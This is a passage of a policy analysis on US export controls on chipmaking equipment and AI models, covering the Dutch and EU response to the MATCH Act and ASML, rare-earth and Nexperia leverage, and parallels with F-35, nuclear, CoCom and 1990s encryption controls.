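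The bill looked unlikely to pass until November 2026. According to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026), a scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping China get restricted chips, then discredited the main opponents of tighter controls. By 3 December, the last senator whose consent the bill needed had agreed to include it in the defence package, but Congress had not yet voted. Eastland reports that the bill still provides for a period of negotiation with allies, followed by American controls on their companies.

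### The Dutch response

The Dutch government began by lobbying in Washington, where Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress on 23 June. He called it "exceptional" to raise Dutch concerns with Congress in person, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. He accepted that sensitive technology shouldn't end up where it could harm Dutch security, but said cooperation had to be voluntary.

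By November the Dutch government was blunter, telling Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. He said that if it passed, the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, relays these remarks from Bloomberg and Reuters.

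Other Europeans cautiously backed him. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that allies should agree on controls, not impose them on each other. France's trade minister said all of the EU's instruments were available but that France would not "react impulsively", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. In early December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami.

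A full ban on servicing in China could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15%, according to an estimate by its finance chief reported in IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The estimate probably includes lost sales of machines, because that share of 2025 sales would be over €4.5 billion, more than half of what ASML earned worldwide from servicing and upgrades.

The Dutch protests may have helped soften the bill's ban on servicing into a licence requirement, but there is little evidence that they did. An amendment that reached the House Rules Committee in June already contained a similar change, so that change can't have been a response to the warnings in November. The licence requirement also helps American companies that sell parts to ASML.

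No Dutch minister is publicly known to have threatened to withhold a lithography machine. The EU could use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that lets it restrict trade with a country that tries to force a member government to change its policy. The procedure takes months and needs support from a large majority of member governments.

The EU could also forbid ASML to obey the American rules, but a similar ban had little success before. After the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU barred European companies from complying with them. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway, because it could not risk losing access to American banks and investors. ASML would face a similar choice, and it also needs American parts.

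China's commerce ministry also warned in April that it would take "necessary measures" if the bill became law. Reiners expects Beijing to punish the Netherlands as an example to others if ASML stops servicing machines in China. The Dutch government could therefore face retaliation from either side over the product that is supposed to give it bargaining power with them.

### Rare earths

In 2025, China got two governments to change course by withholding physical inputs. China is not an ally of either, but the cases help show what the Netherlands lacks.

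On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made with them. China dominates rare-earth processing, and car factories can't run without the magnets. Licences were slow to arrive, and in May Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week. Reiners notes that the controls also hit European companies, which had no part in the dispute.

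The United States accused China of breaking their May truce and retaliated by blocking exports of chip-design software through is-informed letters. In June the two sides agreed to lift both the rare-earth and the software restrictions, and BIS withdrew the letters in early July. The United States conceded little, since it only gave up a restriction it had imposed to get the rare earths flowing again.

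The second round is better evidence. On 29 September BIS extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced far wider controls on rare earths. The controls, much like an American de minimis rule, would have covered foreign-made goods in which certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and each side suspended its new rule for a year. The United States also halved a 20% tariff it had linked to fentanyl. China's licensing rules from April stayed in place.

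The United States suspended a month-old security measure for at least a year. The suspension is hard to explain without rare earths, although Trump also wanted China to buy American soybeans and act against fentanyl.

China met all three of Dylan's conditions. New processing plants take years to build. The minerals earn China little money, while a shortage can stop a car factory, so withholding them would hurt China far less than its buyers. China had also already withstood American tariffs of up to 145%.

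### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It is based in the Netherlands but owned by a Chinese company, Wingtech. According to Bruegel, in 2025 Nexperia began moving production know-how to China and placed oversized orders with a struggling Chinese chipmaker.

On 30 September the Dutch government froze Nexperia's assets, and a court then removed the company's Chinese chief executive. China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company made wafers in Hamburg but sent most of its chips to Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting and packaging. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks.

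The Dutch side had some ability to retaliate, and in late October Nexperia stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. But on 19 November, after China had begun to allow some chip exports, the Dutch government suspended its order. China had not got everything it wanted, because the court's decision on the chief executive remained in force.

An input can give leverage even if it is replaceable, as long as replacing it takes longer than the other side can hold out. Packaging simple chips is not hard, and other companies could eventually have done it. But carmakers test a new part for months before they trust it, and the dispute lasted less than two months.

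The Netherlands had ASML as possible leverage throughout its dispute with China over chips that cost a few cents each. China was buying more than a quarter of ASML's output by value and needed the company's engineers to maintain hundreds of machines. The Dutch government made no public threat to withhold sales or maintenance, and it gave way in under two months.

| | Netherlands and US, 2022–24 | China and US, 2025 | China and Netherlands, 2025 |
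|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Lithography machines | Rare earths and magnets | Packaged chips |
| No easy substitute | Yes, probably for many years | Yes, for several years | Yes, for some months |
| Holder loses less than the target | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Holder can withstand retaliation | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | The Dutch adopted the controls | The US suspended an export rule for a year | The Dutch suspended their order |

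Japan fared less well when it restricted supplies to South Korea, a fellow American ally. In 2019 it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals, citing security, after Korean courts had ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, after a new Korean government had offered a settlement over the labourers. The change of government probably mattered more than the restrictions, which had been in place for almost four years.

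### Could allies act together?

Export controls are a national power in the EU, so any retaliation for a decision about ASML falls on the Netherlands alone. *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond* (Schenk, 2026) proposes pooling this power at EU level and sharing the cost. If American retaliation cost €10 billion a year, that would equal about 0.9% of the Netherlands' national output but less than 0.1% of the EU's.

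Sharing the cost would require other countries to pay, so Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* proposes a solidarity fund for companies hurt by export controls. It also recommends that the EU prepare a set of retaliatory measures with triggers agreed in advance. This would make a response faster and harder for Washington to prevent by lobbying governments one at a time.

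Bruegel is less sure about fully pooling export decisions, because national intelligence services hold the information needed to judge an export and national governments are closer to the companies. It suggests that each country keep the decision but be required to share information and consult the others. That would be easier to agree on, but the Dutch government would still make the final decision and face most of the pressure.

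Germany is the natural first partner. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf make parts that ASML can't do without, and UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов назвал законопроект США о чипах крайне неосторожным* reports, citing Politico, that the MATCH Act could also affect them.

A wider group could include Japan, which makes chipmaking equipment and chemicals, South Korea, which makes most high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan, which makes most AI chips. Together they could stop almost all production of advanced AI chips, and the United States could not replace them for many years. Liu argues that middle powers can turn such specialities into collective bargaining power.

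The five allies would still have trouble sustaining an embargo. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for protection against China or North Korea, and no trade dispute is worth risking that. Their interests also differ from those of the Dutch. The MATCH Act spares the Korean and Taiwanese factories in China, and a shortage of lithography machines would hurt TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix before it hurt the United States. The five could probably make a joint complaint about American policy, but a joint embargo is very hard to imagine.

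The United States launched its own forum for these countries, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to coordinate AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. Japan and South Korea signed the founding declaration at once. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign then, and Taiwan took part without signing.

Members can expect joint investment projects and regular opportunities to be heard in Washington. But the declaration is a statement of intent, not a treaty, and it doesn't oblige the United States to consult them before restricting a model or a machine. The draft American letter that would keep members out of "duplicative initiatives" suggests that some officials also see the group as a way to stop allies from forming a separate coalition.

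### Trading machines for access to models

European governments want assurance that nobody will switch off the models they rely on, and the United States wants tighter controls on lithography, so the two could in principle make a deal. The Centre for Future Generations suggests a related approach, using European export controls to deter others from restricting Europe's access to chips. The same threat could also help deter model cutoffs, although a retaliatory ban on new lithography machines would work much more slowly than a cutoff.

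Trading EUV machines directly for access to American AI models would be a bad bargain for Europe. The United States could still withdraw access after the machines had arrived. Most of the machines also go to Taiwan and South Korea, so chipmakers there would bear the burden of a deal that promised Europe access.

The Netherlands would do better to bargain with servicing in China. It could stop ASML's engineers from maintaining certain Chinese machines for as long as the United States kept its promise on models, and let them return if it didn't. Each side could respond quickly if the other broke the agreement. ASML would lose income and China might retaliate, so the Dutch would need a firm guarantee in return, preferably one enacted by Congress.

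Reiners also believes that "there is a deal to be done", in which European countries would do more to reduce their dependence on China. But the Dutch can use their cooperation as a bargaining chip only while Washington needs it. If the MATCH Act passes, the US government could impose the servicing restrictions by itself after a few months of talks, and would have much less reason to offer concessions for Dutch cooperation.

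## How close are the parallels with controls on conventional and nuclear weapons?

Governments that export weapons have decades of experience with both kinds of control. They can limit what a buyer does with a weapon after delivery, or refuse to supply the weapon, its parts or the equipment for making it.

People who write about AI often draw on experience with weapons controls. Kellerman reports that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed chips that disable themselves if they are in the wrong place, likened AI chips to weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling Nvidia's H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The R Street Institute, however, thinks American arms-export rules do not fit an AI model that runs in the cloud.

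| Arrangement for weapons | Closest counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of weapons after delivery | Location checks and audits for AI chips | Finding a chip doesn't show what it is computing |
| Dependence on the supplier's parts, software and data | ASML's servicing of lithography machines | A factory has to run around the clock, a fighter only sometimes |
| Coded locks on nuclear weapons | The account key for a closed model | The lock travels with the weapon, while the model stays at home |
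| Britain's American-made Trident missiles | An open-weight model on imported chips | The model falls behind within months |
| Limits on uranium enrichment equipment | Limits on lithography machines and AI chips | Nobody can copy enriched uranium |
| Encryption controls of the 1990s | Controls on model weights | Encryption runs on any computer |

### Checking on weapons after delivery

A foreign government that buys American weapons must promise not to pass them on without permission and to use them only for agreed purposes, such as self-defence. American officials check that it keeps these promises through end-use monitoring. The Defense Department monitors weapons that the US government sells, and the State Department monitors those that companies sell directly. For sensitive items such as Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, officials inspect the storage site and regularly count the missiles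 by serial number.

Such counts are hard to keep current during a war. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in closely monitored equipment that the United States had given Ukraine. The review did not examine whether anyone had diverted the weapons.

R Street argues that supporters of the June order against Anthropic can't treat it as an extension of the main American regulations on military exports. Those regulations cover weapons and related technical data, whose customers are defence contractors and whose supply chains officials can inspect. A commercial AI service, by contrast, may have hundreds of millions of users.

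R Street is right about the customers, but the developer of a closed model can read every request, whereas a serial number shows only where a missile is. Monitoring a closed model therefore reveals more about how it is used than monitoring a missile does, but less about who is using it. End-use monitoring suits AI chips better because they have serial numbers and a known first buyer.

### Iran's F-14s

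Iran ordered 80 F-14 fighters from the United States in the 1970s and had received 79 when revolutionaries overthrew the Shah in 1979. After militants seized the American embassy that November, the United States stopped supplying weapons and parts.

Iranian mechanics stripped some of the F-14s to keep others flying, made some parts themselves and bought more on the black market. The planes fought throughout the eight-year war with Iraq. In February 1985 Iran reportedly flew 25 of them over Tehran at once, nearly a third of the original fleet. In 2007 the Pentagon was still worried enough about Iran's supply of parts that it stopped selling surplus ones and had its own retired F-14s shredded. In June 2025, 46 years after the revolution, Israel said it had destroyed two F-14s on the ground in Tehran.

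The embargo shrank Iran's fleet but did not ground it, and it left the United States with something to trade. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran anti-tank missiles and parts for its American air-defence missiles, hoping that Iran would get American hostages in Lebanon released. Militants freed three hostages and then kidnapped three more Americans. Six years after the cutoff, Iran still needed parts badly enough to make a deal, but the United States gained almost nothing.

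Chinese chipmakers could keep their immersion DUV machines running in the same way if ASML stopped servicing them, with support from a much stronger industry than Iran had. But a badly maintained lithography machine would probably lose its value sooner than a badly maintained fighter, because a chip factory needs its machines to align patterns to within a few nanometres all day, while an air force can still use aircraft that fly only occasionally.

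### The F-35 "kill switch"

Modern fighters depend on their supplier far more than the F-14 did. In March 2025, after the United States suspended aid to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether it could disable allies' F-35s by remote command. The idea seems to have started as an unsubstantiated rumour on social media, according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*. Lockheed makes the aircraft and has a commercial interest in denying the rumour, but nobody has produced evidence of a kill switch. The Belgian chief of defence, the Swiss defence ministry and the Pentagon's F-35 office all rejected the claim.

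The dependence behind the rumour is well documented. Trevithick and Rogoway (2025), in *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, describe three forms of it:

- **Parts and repairs.** Many electronic components are sealed, and their owners have to send them to designated facilities for repair. Lockheed also keeps rights to technical data that others would need to do the work.
- **Networks.** An American-controlled computer system manages maintenance and supplies, and crews use it to load mission plans.
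- **Mission data.** Before a flight, crews load a file that helps the aircraft recognise enemy air defences and plot a route around them. Without current data, the pilot is easier to detect and shoot down.

Allies help write their own mission data, and Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* reports that Italy has completed a file by itself, but it did so within an American-run complex. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC* says American policy does not allow partner countries to test independently outside the continental United States. An American squadron took over the complex's work in May 2026, according to DVIDS's *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC* (2026).

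Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at CNAS, expects a fleet without American support to be "quickly" hobbled. She told Breaking Defense (*No, there's no 'kill switch'*, 2025) that the jets could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down and would be hard to keep flying for long. Neither she nor Trevithick and Rogoway estimate how long this would take.

Israel negotiated more independence, so it can run its F-35s outside the American network, install its own software and do major maintenance at home, though it still needs foreign parts. Other countries might try to break into the software. In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, a Dutch defence minister, said that an F-35 could be "jailbroken" like an iPhone. Thubron gives good reasons to doubt this in *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"*. Independent researchers cannot buy an F-35 to look for weaknesses,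 its software reportedly has more than eight million lines of code, and a country that altered it would probably get no more upgrades.

Canada, which had planned to buy nearly 90 F-35s, said in March 2025 that it would reconsider all but the first 16. Giving up the jet is difficult, however. The British analyst Justin Bronk thinks Britain would need a decade and huge investment to build a credible force without it. He also points out that a country's reliance on American satellites, communications and munitions is a bigger problem than its mission data.

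An EUV machine resembles an F-35, since both would keep working for a while without their maker's support. A foreign user who loses access to a closed model must stop using it immediately, because they have no copy to run.

Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, compares military use of foreign AI with buying foreign fighter jets. France sold India Rafale fighters but withheld the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons. Gupta argues that a military that uses foreign AI has this problem with the chips, the model and the cloud at once.

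She also worries about a "soft kill switch", in which a provider slows a model's answers or substitutes a weaker version while denying it. She gives no case of a provider doing this to a foreign military, though the United States did once degrade the civilian GPS signal. A customer could detect much of the loss by regularly giving the model the same test questions and timing the answers, but it would be harder to prove that the provider had acted on purpose.

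### Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme

The United States has also used the F-35 to put pressure on an ally. Turkey joined the programme in 1999 and planned to buy 100 jets, and Turkish companies made more than 900 of the parts. In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy S-400 air-defence missiles from Russia. American officials objected that the S-400's radar could help Russia learn how to detect the F-35, and offered Turkey the American Patriot system instead.

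Turkey went ahead with the purchase, and the first S-400 shipment arrived on 12 July 2019. Five days later, the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme. Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia* reports that six finished jets are still in storage in the United States, and that the Pentagon expected Turkish companies to lose more than $9 billion in future contracts. Congress then banned F-35 transfers to Turkey, and in December 2020 the US government sanctioned Turkey's defence procurement agency.

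This failed to deter Turkey, which bought the missiles anyway, but it may be about to compel Turkey to give them up. Holland and Pamuk (2026), in *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*, report that Trump announced the agreement to do so on 1 December 2026. American law requires Turkey to give up possession of the missiles, not just move them, and officials have to certify this to Congress. Satam (2026), in *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s*, reports that three days after Trump's announcement, nobody had confirmed which country would take the missiles.

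If Turkey hands over the missiles, the pressure will have taken more than seven years to work. The F-35 won't be the only reason, because Turkey also wants the sanctions lifted and relations between the two presidents have improved. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says Türkiye willing to give up S-400s for F-35s* adds that Turkey's defence minister wanted to settle the matter before Democrats take control of Congress in early 2027.

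The United States had to replace the Turkish suppliers, which the Pentagon expected to cost $500 million to $600 million. Turkey continued developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in February 2024. The Kaan uses American engines, so Turkey's substitute for one American product depends on another, much like a national AI model trained on Nvidia chips.

The condition placed on Turkey also has a counterpart in AI. Woodward and Rogoyski expect producers to demand political alignment, such as limits on working with China, in return for access to models. They write that the United Arab Emirates has already accepted such terms in its AI partnership with the United States. But losing access to a model could disrupt hospitals and ministries that may use it every day, whereas Turkey had never flown the jets at home.

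### Locks and second keys on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. In later versions, a few wrong attempts disable the weapon. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, after visitors from Congress had found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by only one American sentry.

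A dual-key system requires two governments to act together. Between 1958 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles. A British officer's key launched the missile, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The United States still keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries for allied aircraft to carry. Trevithick and Rogoway note that the United States would release the bombs from its custody only right before an approved use.

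A closed model also does nothing without permission, because the server checks the user's key before each answer. Some people have proposed AI chips that would stop working unless they regularly received permission. These would be even closer to a permissive action link, because the lock would be inside a device that someone else holds.

Such a lock suits a bomb much better than a data centre. A bomb's owner hopes never to use it, so a lock that wrongly stays shut does no harm in peacetime, while a data centre would need permission all the time to keep running.

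The locks are also meant to protect weapons from theft or seizure. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut the power to Incirlik air base, where analysts believe the United States stored dozens of nuclear bombs, and arrested its Turkish commander. A closed model on American servers faces no such danger abroad. People abroad can obtain an open-weight model, but a lock would not help, since anyone with the weights can run them on other software. Woodward and Rogoyski note that users can also remove a published model's safeguards through further training.

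An American developer could send encrypted weights to an allied data centre and require keys from both governments to decrypt them. This would be a true dual key, but it would do little for an ally that fears a cutoff. The dual-key arrangement for the Thor missiles let Britain veto their use, but Britain could not fire them without American consent.

### Britain's Trident missiles

Britain's present nuclear force depends on the United States for its missiles but not for permission to fire them. Only the prime minister can authorise their use, and British crews need no American code. Britain builds its own warheads, but its submarines carry American-made Trident missiles. These come from a stock that Britain shares with the United States at Kings Bay in Georgia, where American workers also service them.

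Britain can therefore use its nuclear weapons independently, but it relies on the United States for supplies. In 2014 the Trident Commission, an independent British inquiry, judged that if the United States ended all cooperation, Britain's nuclear capability would probably last for months rather than years. Britain could therefore keep its capability through a crisis, but not through a long dispute with the United States.

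Britain learned about this dependence in 1962, when the United States cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile that Britain was counting on for its bombers. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan persuaded President Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris submarine missiles instead. In return, Macmillan agreed to assign the force to NATO except when Britain's supreme national interests were at stake. The 1963 supply agreement is still in force, and the two governments extended it to Trident in the 1980s.

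A country that runs an open-weight model at home on imported chips is in a similar position. Its hardware may well last longer than Britain's missiles would without American help, but its model would go out of date much faster than a missile, because a missile only has to get past defences that change slowly.

The Trident arrangement also rests on unusual trust. The United States hands over complete missiles, but the AI equivalent would require a developer to give a foreign government the weights of its best closed model, which the government could then copy.

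### Enrichment equipment and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the useful isotope, uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. Gas centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas at high speed, but each one separates very little, so an enrichment plant connects thousands of them.

Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units. Producing 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 4,800 units if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. A centrifuge of Iran's first model produces about 0.8 units a year, so the job would take 6,000 machines (4,800 / 0.8) a year, or 12,000 machines six months.

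The same arithmetic applies to training a large AI model. If training takes four months on 25,000 chips, it takes about two on 50,000. In both cases, a government can delay completion by limiting the number of machines.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once a model has been trained, because copying the model takes only storage and a network connection, while making a second bomb takes another 4,800 units of enrichment work. Nuclear inspectors can weigh a country's uranium and look for a shortfall, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves no shortfall to find. Controls on centrifuges and fissile material also support each other, whereas once a model has been published, controls on AI chips can do little except limit how widely people can run it.

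The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates controls on nuclear equipment. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test prompted the main suppliers to begin meeting the next year, and the group now has 48 members. Under its guidelines, a member should export reactors or enrichment plants only if the buyer accepts international inspections. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the group extended its controls to goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, such as special steels and precision machine tools. The guidelines aren't a treaty, and each government issues its own licences.

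Export controls have delayed nuclear programmes but not reliably stopped them. The engineer A. Q. Khan worked on centrifuges for a Dutch company in the early 1970s, then took designs and the names of suppliers to Pakistan. Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The former ASML engineers in Shenzhen likewise took experience with them, which customs checks could not stop.

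Still, Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today only nine do. The supply controls don't account for all of this, because American protection gave many allies less reason to build a bomb, and most countries promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build one.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a bargain that AI controls lack. Countries that give up nuclear weapons are entitled to peaceful nuclear technology, and the existing nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. China and Russia also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, while controls on AI chips mainly target China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see chip security as something that even bitter adversaries could share, but China would be unlikely to join a scheme in which only American officials could switch off the chips.

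AI chips are also much easier to smuggle than enrichment plants. Kellerman cites a median estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, equal to about 10% of the country's computing capacity for training. Lithography machines are a closer match for enrichment equipment.

### CoCom and the Soviet Union

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. CoCom began work in 1950 and eventually had 17 members. It was not based on a treaty, but any member could block another's request to export a listed item.

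CoCom lasted 44 years, and the Soviet Union never caught up in computing. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, and the first Soviet-bloc versions appeared in the early 1970s. By then IBM had moved on to its next generation. Central planning also held back Soviet industry, so CoCom was only part of the reason for the lag.

The sale of a few machines could do lasting damage to the controls. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold a Leningrad shipyard four advanced milling machines for making submarine propellers, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The sellers described them on the export papers as simpler models. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived. The sale of an EUV machine would be harder to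 hide because ASML installs and monitors each one.

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has more members but less power, because no member can veto another's exports. Russia belongs to it and can block changes to the control lists, which helps explain why the United States took its concerns about lithography directly to the Netherlands and Japan.

Woodward and Rogoyski contrast CoCom, which restricted machines and blueprints, with the June order against Anthropic, which restricted a running service. They call this a shift "from controlling things to controlling relationships". This slightly overstates the difference, since buyers of F-35s and Trident missiles also depend on a continuing relationship with the supplier. But a foreign customer can now have such a relationship without ever receiving a physical item.

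### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States used to treat strong encryption as a munition. In the early 1990s, companies could easily export only software with short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. In January 1997, a student at Berkeley used about 250 computers to find such a key in three and a half hours. The 128-bit keys available to Americans had 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, far too many for any computer to try.

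Export controls did not keep the stronger software in the country. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. His supporters later printed the code in books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years but never charged him. By 2000 it had relaxed most of the controls.

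Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the export controls on encryption failed, and that open-weight models raise the same problem. The controls did fail to stop anyone determined to get strong encryption. But many foreigners used the weak version that came with their American software, so for a few years the controls affected ordinary users. The controls also left a flaw that lasted until at least 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

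The encryption program PGP could run on any home computer, so the American government could not limit its use by restricting hardware, whereas it can with the largest open-weight models.

The politics of encryption controls are a closer match. American software companies complained that they were losing foreign customers to rivals who could sell stronger products, and their lobbying helped end the controls. Arms makers are less likely to fight their own government, because it is usually their biggest customer and foreigners can't buy without its approval. AI developers sell mainly to companies and the public. Woodward and Rogoyski think this makes American assurances to allies less believable than they were for GPS, because a private developer also has to answer to its shareholders and creditors. Developers also have a commercial reason to resist cutoffs, because foreign customers bring in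 a growing share of their revenue, but this did not keep Fable 5 running in June 2026.
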